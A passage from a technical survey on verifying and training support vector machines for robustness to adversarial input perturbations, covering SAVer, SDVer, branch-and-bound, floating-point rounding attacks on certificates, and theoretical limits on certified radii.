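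Multiplication is the difficult operation. If A and B are the varying parts of two forms, then

(a_0 + A)(b_0 + B) = a_0b_0 + a_0B + b_0A + AB.

AB is the only nonlinear term. SAVer finds its exact range with an algorithm by Skalna and Hladík, which takes time proportional to n log n. It then adds the midpoint of that range to the constant and half the width to the error term. Ordinary affine arithmetic would create a new ε for every product, so at least one for each support vector, and none of them would cancel. SAVer uses a single error term, so the form stays the same length throughout.

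Neither mode is always tighter. Ranzato and Zanella give the example

(1 + 2u − v)² − ¼(2 + u + v)²,

with u and v between −1 and 1. The true range is −2.4 to 15. Intervals give −4 to 16 and affine forms give −7 to 15, so using both gives −4 to 15. The published calculation for affine forms gives −6 to 14, which is wrong, because the value at u = 1, v = −1 is 15. The mistake is that it subtracts the error term of one square from that of the other instead of adding them. In their example with four support vectors, the error terms do add.

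Affine forms lose more precision as the degree rises. If z = 2 + ε with ε between −1 and 1, then z³ runs from 1 to 27. Intervals give exactly this range, but the affine form gives −4.5 to 27. SAVer therefore runs both modes, intersects the final ranges for each pairwise machine, and then counts votes.

For a linear kernel, SAVer combines the support vectors into one weight vector, and the interval result for each pair of classes is exact. If the interval contains zero, one corner of the box gives a perturbation that changes the output of that pair's classifier. Combining the support vectors is also practical at degree 2, where all the coefficients fit in an n × n matrix. But at degree 9 with 784 pixels, the polynomial has about 3 × 10²⁰ monomials, so a verifier has to work with the kernel sum.

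### What SAVer proved

Ranzato and Zanella trained classifiers on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used linear kernels, Gaussian kernels, and polynomial kernels of degree 2, 3 and 9. Among the polynomial kernels, they print percentages only for degree 9, on images from the first 100 in the MNIST test set. They compare these percentages with results they read off published charts for DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks. In the table, each column heading is the largest change allowed per pixel.

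| Verifier and classifier | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVer, degree 9 | 100% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| SAVer, Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepPoly, adversarially trained network | 100% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 80% |
| DeepPoly, standard network | 100% | 95% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

A change of 0.03 is about 8 grey levels out of 255. The degree-9 percentages fit one, two and three unproved images out of a total of 90 to 92, which is presumably the number the classifier got right. The sample is therefore small, and an unproved image may still be robust. SAVer could prove more about these support vector machines than DeepPoly could about these two networks, but the comparison does not show which verifier is more precise, because the classifiers differ too.

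On a desktop processor, the interval mode takes a few milliseconds per image and the affine mode takes at most half a second. In a shorter paper also titled *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Zanella (2019) reports about 417 milliseconds per image for the Gaussian kernel, regardless of box size. SAVer proved 99.83% of MNIST test images robust to changes of 0.01 per pixel, 93.58% at 0.05, 48.02% at 0.08 and 16.38% at 0.10.

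Hein and Andriushchenko's slope bound for a Gaussian kernel guaranteed an average ℓ2 radius of 0.058 on MNIST. A box of half-width 0.05 contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.05, so SAVer's result guarantees that ℓ2 radius for 93.58% of images. The two results are roughly similar in ℓ2, but an ℓ2 radius of 0.058 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.002, compared with SAVer's 0.05.

Robustness was harder to prove on Fashion-MNIST, especially for picture frames. Ranzato and Zanella explain the result for frames by noting that the borders of digit images are mostly empty, while clothing often reaches the edge.

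They also found that the percentage proved robust fell as the training set grew, and attributed this to overfitting. The verifier's bounds may also have become looser, because a larger training set usually produces more support vectors and SAVer bounds the non-linear part of each one separately. The experiment does not separate this effect from an actual drop in the classifier's robustness.

### A tighter bound from Lagrange multipliers

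Liu, Gu and Qin present SDVer, a verifier that adjusts its bound to each input, in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*. They treat the classifier as a neural network with one hidden layer. For a polynomial kernel, hidden unit i computes z_i = x_i·x + c and then h_i = z_i^d, and the output is Σ β_i h_i + b. Verification means minimizing this output over the box, which is generally a non-convex problem.

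SDVer replaces the two sets of equations with penalties, weighted by multipliers μ_i for violations of z_i = x_i·x + c and λ_i for violations of h_i = z_i^d. With the multipliers fixed, the problem splits into parts that are easy to minimize exactly: a linear function over the box, a linear function of each h_i, and a function of one variable for each z_i. For any choice of multipliers, the sum of these minima is at most the true lowest score.

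For a polynomial kernel, the best λ_i is always −β_i. Any other value makes the program minimise over z_i and h_i separately when it could minimise over z_i alone. The bound then becomes

b + Σ_i min_z [β_i z^d + μ_i(z − c)] − max_x Σ_i μ_i x_i·x,

where z runs over the interval for x_i·x + c and x runs over the box. Each μ_i takes a linear piece out of one support vector's term and puts it into the last sum, where the pieces can cancel.

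Setting every μ_i to zero in this form gives the interval bound with exact powers. At degree 2, setting each μ_i to minus the slope of its term at the centre of the box gives the affine bound. Both of SAVer's modes in effect replace each term with a straight line below it, and the multipliers can reproduce any such line, so with the best multipliers SDVer's bound for a pair of classes is at least as tight as both, at every degree. For the classifier with four support vectors, the best multipliers prove that the score is at least 0.33 over the published box, compared with 0.14 for affine arithmetic and a true minimum of 0.89. The remaining gap to the true minimum comes from bounding the curvature of each term separately.

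SDVer starts with all multipliers at zero and repeatedly solves the separate parts. After each solution, it adjusts each multiplier according to how far the solution violates the corresponding equation. These are subgradient steps, and their size is set by Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. SDVer stops when the bound is positive, which proves robustness, or when the bound is within 0.001 of the score at the current candidate input. The step limit was as high as 10.35 million. Fixing λ_i at −β_i from the start would halve the number of multipliers for a polynomial kernel.

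Liu, Gu and Qin compared the two verifiers on four pairs of classes, using the first 100 images of each test set.

| Pair | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | SDVer slightly better | Same | SDVer clearly better |
| Digits 4 and 9 | SDVer slightly better | SDVer slightly better | SDVer clearly better |
| Ankle boot and bag | SDVer slightly better | SDVer slightly better | SDVer clearly better |
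| Shirt and coat | Same | Same | SDVer better |

The paper's conclusion that SDVer does better for non-linear kernels is therefore based mainly on its results for the Gaussian kernel. A bound can still be tighter when the percentages are equal, because raising it from −2 to −1 proves no additional image robust. The paper concedes that SDVer is no faster and leaves classifiers with more than two classes to future work.

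### From a box to a radius

Either verifier can compute an ℓ∞ radius by bisection, described earlier. The search can start with zero as the lower end and the size of a successful attack as the upper end. Starting from a range of 0 to 0.1, ten tests locate the radius to within 0.0001. At 0.4 seconds per test, that takes about 4 seconds per image, or 11 hours for 10,000 images. SDVer can save time by starting each test with the multipliers from the previous one, since any multipliers give a valid bound.

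The Taylor bound requires less computation for this purpose. Once a program has computed the bound's coefficients g_1, …, g_d, testing each further radius takes only a few multiplications, while SAVer has to process every support vector again.

Which method certifies the larger ℓ∞ radius depends on the classifier. The Taylor bound also keeps the cancellation in the curvature, as in the example with four support vectors, while SAVer's affine forms lose it. But the affine forms avoid the conversion from ℓ2, which multiplies the Taylor bound's quadratic term by n. At degree 2, their loss from curvature is r² Σ |β_i|‖x_i‖₁² over the support vectors whose quadratic terms can lower the margin, while the Taylor bound loses n·r²‖M‖. SAVer therefore tends to certify the larger radius when the images are mostly black, because ‖x_i‖₁² is then much smaller than n‖x_i‖₂², and the Taylor bound tends to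 do so when there is strong cancellation between classes.

Slope bounds are the natural choice for ℓ2 perturbations because the box that encloses an ℓ2 ball of radius r has corners √n·r from the input. For an image with 784 pixels, a box verifier must therefore check perturbations of length up to 28r.

### Splitting the box until the answer is exact

A verifier that returns "unknown" for a box can split the box and try again on the pieces, a method called branch and bound. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to polynomial networks, a related class of models that have no activation functions. Each hidden unit in a polynomial network multiplies several linear functions of the input, whereas a kernel classifier raises one linear function to a power.

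For each rival class, let g be the score of the predicted class minus the rival's score. The method, VPN, repeats three steps:

1. Search for a low value of g in the current box by gradient descent. If g is zero or negative somewhere, the input is not robust.
2. Compute a lower limit on g over the box. If it is positive, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, halve the box along its widest side and continue with both pieces.

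If no box remains, the method has proved robustness against that rival.

The lower limit comes from adding a convex function to g. If coordinate k runs from l_k to u_k, let

g_α(z) = g(z) + α Σ_k (z_k − l_k)(z_k − u_k).

Every product in the sum is zero or negative inside the box, so g_α never exceeds g there. The sum adds 2α to every eigenvalue of g's matrix of second derivatives. If α is at least half the size of the most negative eigenvalue of that matrix anywhere in the box, g_α is convex there, and gradient descent can approach its global minimum. The minimum of g_α is below that of g by at most α Σ_k (u_k − l_k)²/4, so the bound improves as the boxes shrink.

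The same method applies to a polynomial-kernel classifier, because its score is twice differentiable. At degree 2, the second derivatives are constant and a program can compute the best α exactly. For the classifier with four support vectors, the lower limit before any splitting is 0.83.

At higher degrees, VPN uses interval arithmetic to bound every second derivative over the box. It then defines a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is below that of every possible second-derivative matrix, and estimates that eigenvalue by repeated multiplication. For 96 × 96 colour images, this matrix would have about 760 million entries, so VPN multiplies by it without storing it.

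Two of these steps need care in a strict proof. As with the Taylor bound, stopping the repeated multiplication early can make the eigenvalue estimate, and so α, too small. Gradient descent approaches the minimum of g_α from above, so the value it reaches is not quite a lower bound. The minimum over the box of the tangent plane at that point is a lower bound, because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. This minimum is easy to compute because the plane is linear.

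Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested three kinds of lower limit on networks of degree 4. The next table gives the percentage of test images that each proved robust. The last column gives the highest percentage any verifier could prove robust, since attacks succeeded on the rest. Zonotopes are sets described by affine forms, so the zonotope method resembles SAVer's second mode.

| Images and largest change | Intervals | Zonotopes | Convex lower limit | Upper limit |
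|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.015 | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, 0.026 | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |

The convex limit took between 50 and 275 seconds, while zonotopes took less than 4. At degree 2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can find the exact minimum of a quadratic function. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, both proved the same 277 images robust, but VPN took 1 second and Gurobi took 250.

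In theory, splitting eventually gives an exact answer, but the verifier often reaches its time limit first. In the last row of the table, 14% of images remained undecided. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that the method does not scale to high-degree networks, which suggests that it would also be impractical for a degree-9 kernel on images.

### How the older results stand in 2026

The proofs behind SAVer and SDVer still hold, but the comparison with neural networks is out of date. It used two small networks and a verifier from 2019, and neural network verifiers have improved since then.

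In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran large-scale attacks on Gaussian and Laplace kernel classifiers using several image collections. They describe these classifiers as challenging to certify because the decision boundary is not convex. They estimated each image's distance from the boundary by combining bisection with an attack instead of a verifier, so each estimate is an upper bound on the exact radius.

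Yadav and colleagues' results suggest that kernel classifiers can resist fairly large changes to their inputs. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, one type of Gaussian classifier kept 73.4% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 40/255 (about 0.157). A network trained to resist attacks kept 28.0%, and a Gaussian support vector machine kept 16.2%. They did not test polynomial kernels, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers.

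### When rounding makes a certificate false

Every bound so far assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds most results to the nearest number it can store, so the radius it certifies may be slightly larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that an attacker can exploit this gap.

They began with linear classifiers, whose exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. Their attack moves the input straight toward the boundary by the computed radius. It then tries thousands of nearby perturbations, changing each coordinate by at most two steps between neighbouring floating-point numbers. It succeeds if one of them changes the prediction without exceeding the computed radius. For random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack succeeded about half the time, which is consistent with rounding being as likely to increase a radius as to reduce it.

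They also attacked 45 linear support vector machines, one for each pair of MNIST digits, and succeeded against 44 of them. The highest success rate was 23.24%, for the digits 1 and 5. In one case, with pixels from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation had length 333.6087764918924. Part of the success came from rounding in the perturbation's length. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on that length, the attack still succeeded against 11 machines, but on at most 0.16% of images.

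Verifiers for neural networks failed too. One based on an exact optimisation solver wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 perturbed MNIST images for an ordinarily trained network. A verifier can therefore be wrong even when its algorithm is proven exact, if the program that runs it doesn't account for rounding errors.

The error in a radius depends on the classifier and the input, so subtracting the same small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein constructed linear classifiers for which the error reached about 1,000.

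Polynomial kernels are especially vulnerable to rounding error when the support vectors' terms nearly cancel. For the earlier pair of training points (1, ε) and (1, −ε), now with ε = 10⁻⁶, the score at the input (1, 1) is a million, but it is the difference of two terms of about 2.5 × 10¹¹. In single precision, consecutive numbers that large are 16,384 apart, so rounding alone can change the score by more than 1%. A certificate that relies on the computed margin can be wrong by a similar proportion.

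Outward rounding keeps floating-point errors from making the reported radius too large. The program replaces each number with an interval and rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the true value always stays inside. It then reports the lower end of the final radius. When Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein computed radii for their random linear classifiers this way, the success rate of their attack fell to zero. SAVer also uses directed rounding, in both its interval and affine modes. The paper on SDVer describes no such protection.

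Outward rounding need not slow down the search for a radius. A program can run the bisection in ordinary arithmetic and then repeat only the last successful test with outward rounding, rounding the margin down and ω(r) up. If the repeated test fails, the program tries a slightly smaller radius. SDVer could do the same, because rounding errors in the multipliers don't invalidate its bound, and only the final evaluation of the bound needs outward rounding.

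The deployed classifier also rounds, so its computed score can have the wrong sign where the exact score is positive. Outward-rounded intervals cover this case if the classifier performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision, because each of its rounded results then lies inside the corresponding interval. Affine forms and slope bounds do not guarantee this, so they need a separate allowance for the classifier's rounding, like the one Murray adds for neural networks.

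## Training for larger radii, and how large they can be

A certificate is computed for a fixed, trained classifier, but training can enlarge the certified radius by raising the margin relative to the slope. Ordinary support vector training already does something similar, because it penalises ‖w‖, which limits the slope.

### What the penalty on ‖w‖ protects

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that this penalty amounts to guarding against an adversary who moves the training points. Take a linear classifier and let the adversary displace each training point x_i by some δ_i, with a total budget Σ‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ T for the whole training set. The loss at a point is max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), the allowance ξ_i that the point needs. If no linear classifier separates the training set, then for every w and b

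worst total loss = Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)) + T‖w‖.

Moving a point by δ_i lowers y_i f(x_i) by at most ‖w‖‖δ_i‖, so the adversary can raise the total loss by at most T‖w‖, however it divides the budget T among the points. It reaches this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, whose loss is already positive. Such a point exists for every w and b because the classes cannot be separated.

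When the classes can be separated, the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the worst loss. Separability is common for polynomial kernels, since a kernel with c > 0 and a high enough degree separates any training set of distinct points.

Standard training penalises ½‖w‖² instead of T‖w‖. Comparing the optimality conditions of the two problems shows that a classifier trained with constant C corresponds to a budget of T = ‖w‖/C. In the LIBSVM training run discussed earlier, C was 1 and ‖w‖ was at most 7.9, so the budget was at most 7.9. That is at most about 0.06 for each of the 132 support vectors if it is divided equally, in a feature space where every input has length 1.

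For kernels, the theorem is the same except that the adversary displaces feature vectors. Xu and colleagues connect this to the input space with a lemma that accepts any bound on how far φ can move. For the kernel (x·y)^d, the bound derived earlier shows that the budget covers input perturbations of sizes r_i whenever

Σ [(‖x_i‖ + r_i)^d − ‖x_i‖^d] ≤ T.

For small perturbations of inputs of length 1, the sizes r_i can therefore add up to about T/d. The total loss on the perturbed training set is then at most the training loss plus T‖w‖. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the number of errors has the same upper bound. This gives no guarantee for any particular point, since the adversary may use the entire perturbation budget on that point. Protecting each of 1,000 points against a full-sized perturbation would require a penalty 1,000 times as large, which Xu and colleagues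 consider far too conservative.

They also use the theorem to prove that support vector machines generalise, by treating test points as displaced copies of training points. With enough data, almost every test point has a training point of its own class within a distance ε. But the proof divides the input space into cells of side ε/√n. For 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, there are 28⁷⁸⁴ cells, so the proof gives no guarantee for training sets of realistic size.

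Ribeiro and colleagues give every training point its own ball of radius ρ in feature space instead of a share of a common budget. Their loss for regression, (|y − f(x)| + ρ‖w‖)², does not split into an error term and a penalty, but they get around this with the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η),

where the minimum is at η = a/(a + b) for positive a and b. With η fixed at each training point, the problem becomes ordinary kernel ridge regression with weighted points. Their algorithm alternates between solving that problem and updating the weights, and usually converges in a few rounds. They also prove error bounds that allow ρ to be chosen without knowing how noisy the data are. Those bounds concern the accuracy of predictions and do not certify a radius.

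### Penalising the slope at the training points

Hein and Andriushchenko penalise the slope directly with a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which averages ‖∇f_l(x_j) − ∇f_m(x_j)‖² over all training points x_j and all pairs of classes l and m. Adding the same function to every class's score does not affect the prediction, and it changes neither the penalty nor the training loss.

For a kernel classifier, the penalty is convex. The score is linear in the coefficients β_i, and so is its gradient at any fixed point. The squared length of a linear function is a convex quadratic. For two classes and a polynomial kernel, the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

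Σ_is β_i β_s (x_i·x_s) Σ_j (x_i·x_j + c)^(d−1) (x_s·x_j + c)^(d−1),

which requires only dot products between training points. Hein and Andriushchenko combine the penalty with the cross-entropy loss, which is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

They tested it on MNIST with a Gaussian kernel. Both distances in the table are ℓ2 averages.

| Penalty | Test error | Certified radius | Attack distance |
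|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 |
| ‖w‖² | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 |
| Gradient differences | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 |

Compared with the standard penalty, the gradient penalty increased the attack distance by 63% but reduced the certified radius by 22%. The attack distance is 69 times the certified radius with the gradient penalty and 33 times with the standard penalty, so either classifier could have the larger true average radius. Hein and Andriushchenko take the attack distances as evidence that the gradient penalty improves robustness, and their pictures partly support this. On one image of a 1, the attack needed a change of length 1.2 to make the standard classifier label it a 7. It needed a change of length 3.5 to make the classifier trained with the gradient penalty label it an 8, and the altered image looked partly like an 8.

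The penalty can also be lower for a less robust classifier, because it measures the slope only at the training points. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training points are −1 and +1, with those numbers as their labels. The scores x and (3x − x³)/2 both equal −1 and +1 there. The cubic is flat at both points, so its penalty is zero, while the straight line has a slope of 1. But the cubic returns to zero at √3, so its exact radius at the point 1 is 0.73, compared with 1 for the straight line.

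### Putting the perturbation into the constraints

Maggioni and Spinelli require each training point to keep its margin after the worst perturbation. Let ρ_i be the farthest that φ(x_i) can move when x_i moves by its permitted amount. In the version they tested, training solves a linear program:

minimise Σ s_j + ν Σ ξ_i, subject to

y_i f(x_i) − ρ_i Σ_j s_j √k(x_j, x_j) ≥ 1 − ξ_i,

−s_j ≤ β_j ≤ s_j and ξ_i ≥ 0.

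The constant ν sets how heavily the objective penalises a violation, and s_j can equal |β_j| at the optimum. The subtracted term is the coarse feature-space bound discussed earlier, which ignores cancellation. A second step shifts the bias to minimise the number of training points that a perturbation might push across the boundary. The coefficients of the resulting classifier need not sum to zero, so computing ‖w‖² requires the full double sum given earlier.

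Maggioni and Spinelli compared this model with the same model without perturbations on twelve public datasets, averaging over 96 random splits into training and test data. For each dataset, they used the kernel and scaling with the lowest test error. On four datasets this was a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3, with the following test errors.

| Dataset | Degree | No perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
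|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 2 | 1.64% | 1.65% | 1.57% | 0.55% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2 | 3.02% | 2.63% | 2.65% | 2.39% |
| Blood transfusion | 3 | 20.72% | 20.60% | 20.55% | 20.64% |
| Mammographic mass | 2 | 15.71% | 15.49% | 15.42% | 15.54% |

The gains are mostly small. The largest, on the dermatology data, is about one fewer misclassified patient in each test set of 90. The paper states that every robust model beat its ordinary counterpart, but 3 of the 36 robust results are slightly worse. More importantly, these errors were measured on unperturbed test points, so they show that the extra term can improve accuracy, as other forms of regularisation do, but not how far a test point can move before its prediction changes.

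A loose bound also harmed training on the breast cancer data. Once the permitted perturbation exceeded a thousandth of the largest standard deviation of any feature, the classifier labelled every malignant tumour benign. The features were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so this threshold was at most about 0.0005.

Neural networks have a similar problem. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued that a small Lipschitz constant can in principle make a network robust, but that the usual ways of computing the constant are too crude to train with. Anil, Lucas and Grosse responded by using an activation function that sorts its inputs, and proved that such networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 even under strict limits on the weights.

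A new input needs its own certificate, computed from the trained coefficients by one of the bounds above, because robustness at the training points extends only to inputs very close to them. If no perturbation up to r changes the prediction at a training point, an input at distance t ≤ r from that point has a guaranteed radius of r − t, and an input farther away has no guarantee. With r = 0.0005, a new patient would have to be almost identical to a patient in the training set to be covered.

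### Limits set by the data

No training method can produce large radii if the classes lie close together. When a classifier is right about two points from different classes, the safe balls around them cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most the distance between the points. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measured the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class, with every image scaled to length 1. The average was 0.72 for the digits 4 and 5, and 0.39 for photographs of aeroplanes and cars.

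They also prove tighter limits for particular families of classifiers. For a linear classifier that makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average distance to the boundary is the average of y(w·x + b)/‖w‖. The bias cancels, which leaves the dot product of a unit vector with half the difference between the class means μ₊ and μ₋. Therefore

average radius ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

A linear classifier cannot be both accurate and robust if the class means nearly coincide, however it was trained. Allowing errors raises the limit on robustness; at the extreme, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. For a classifier with no bias term and an error rate R, the limit rises by 2MR, where M is the length of the longest input.

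For quadratic scores xᵀAx, the class means no longer matter. The limit depends instead on C₊ and C₋, the average of xxᵀ over each class:

average radius ≤ 2√(K‖½(C₊ − C₋)‖_*).

Here ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The theorem assumes that A has eigenvalues of both signs and that the largest and smallest differ in size by at most a factor K. Errors add 2M²KR under the root. (The paper prints M instead of M², which makes no difference for inputs of length 1.)

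Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the two limits with tiny images that contain one line, either vertical or horizontal. They add a small number a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes only by total brightness. For 2 × 2 images, its average radius is at most 2a, or 0.1 when a = 0.05. The quadratic score

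x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

detects the direction of the line. Both factors are ±1 on every image, and setting either to zero takes a change of length 1/√2, so the exact radius is 0.707 for any a.

Support vector training produces this score by itself. With a = 0, the kernel (x·y)² and C of at least ½, training gives the four images coefficients of ±½, and the resulting weighted sum is exactly the quadratic above. The Taylor bound then certifies a radius of 0.414 at each image.

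On real images, Fawzi and colleagues estimated the average radius at the training points with an attack, so the distances below are upper bounds on that average.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: attack distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
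| Gaussian, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The difference between the class means limits the radius of linear classifiers to about 0.14 on the digits and 0.06 on the photographs, apart from the allowance for errors. For quadratic scores the limits are 1.4 and 0.87, which add little because a score xᵀAx is zero at the origin, so the radius of an image of length 1 cannot exceed 1.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in such tests. For the digit classifiers of degree 1 to 3, random noise had to be 10 to 12 times as long as the attack's perturbation to change more than 1% of predictions.

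### Limits on the certificates

Applying the linear argument in feature space gives a limit on the feature-space certificate. For an error-free classifier and equally common classes, the average of m(x)/‖w‖ is at most D, half the distance between the class means in feature space. D² is the average of y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of training points, so one can compute it before training anything. For inputs of length 1 and c = 0, the average certified radius at the training points is then at most

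(1 + D)^(1/d) − 1.

D cannot exceed 1. When the degree is even, kernel values are never negative, which lowers the limit to 1/√2. The feature-space certificate therefore averages at most 0.307 at degree 2 and 0.260 at degree 3, even for the best possible data, though the exact radii can be much larger.

Certified radii are far smaller when the data have no clear pattern. If the labels are random, D is about 1/√P for P training points, so with 60,000 points and degree 2, the certified radius averages at most about 0.002.

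Random labels also force the true slope up. Suppose a degree-2 score xᵀMx + b gives each of P training points a margin of at least 1, and let S = Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ. With equally many points in each class, adding up the margins gives

P ≤ Σ_ij M_ij S_ij ≤ ‖M‖‖S‖_*.

For random labels and inputs of length 1, the Frobenius norm of S is typically no more than about √P, and the nuclear norm of S is at most √n times its Frobenius norm. So ‖M‖ is at least about √(P/n), and the Lipschitz constant on the unit ball is at least twice that. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, this lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 17.5, so a certificate based only on this constant gives a radius of at most about 0.057 at a margin of 1.

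Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proposed a general version in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020). They conjectured that a two-layer network with k hidden units that fits P generic data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(P/k). For polynomial activations of degree p, they proved this when P is about n^p. Adding support vectors to a kernel classifier cannot get around this limit while the degree stays at 2. The classifier can have as many units as training points, but any quadratic form in n variables needs only n units, one for each eigenvector of M, and with k = n the law gives the same √(P/n).

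### Choosing the degree, offset, scaling and C

Raising the kernel's degree from 1 to 3 reduced the test error on both the digits and the photographs, but it increased the attack distance only on the digits. A higher degree also shrinks the certified radius for a given feature-space margin. A sensible choice is therefore the lowest degree that separates the classes well. Degree 2 also makes the exact ℓ2 radius easy to compute.

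A positive offset c lets the classifier use linear differences between the classes. In the one-dimensional example with training points 1 and 7, raising c from 0 to 100 moves the boundary from 5 to 4.27. At the point 7, the exact radius grows from 2 to 2.73 and the Taylor radius from 1.54 to 2.39, while both radii at the point 1 fall from 4 to 3.27. Evidence from real data concerns only accuracy. In Maggioni and Spinelli's experiments, all four winning kernels of degree 2 or 3 had a positive offset, which they set to the largest standard deviation of any feature.

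Leaving the features unscaled gave Maggioni and Spinelli their worst results on the breast cancer and Parkinson's disease data, but their best results on four of the twelve datasets. For robustness, the choice of scaling should depend on which perturbations are plausible. Xu and colleagues point out that giving all features the same variance amounts to assuming larger disturbances in the features that vary more. That assumption is wrong if an attacker can change every feature equally.

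Lowering C strengthens the penalty on ‖w‖, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiment, adding the standard penalty raised the certified radius but lowered the attack distance. When the classes are equally large and C is small enough, every coefficient is at its upper limit, and lowering C further only rescales the kernel sum, which has no benefit. The best value of C can't be determined from ‖w‖ or the training margin, so it is safer to compare the certified radii and accuracy of several candidates on held-out data.
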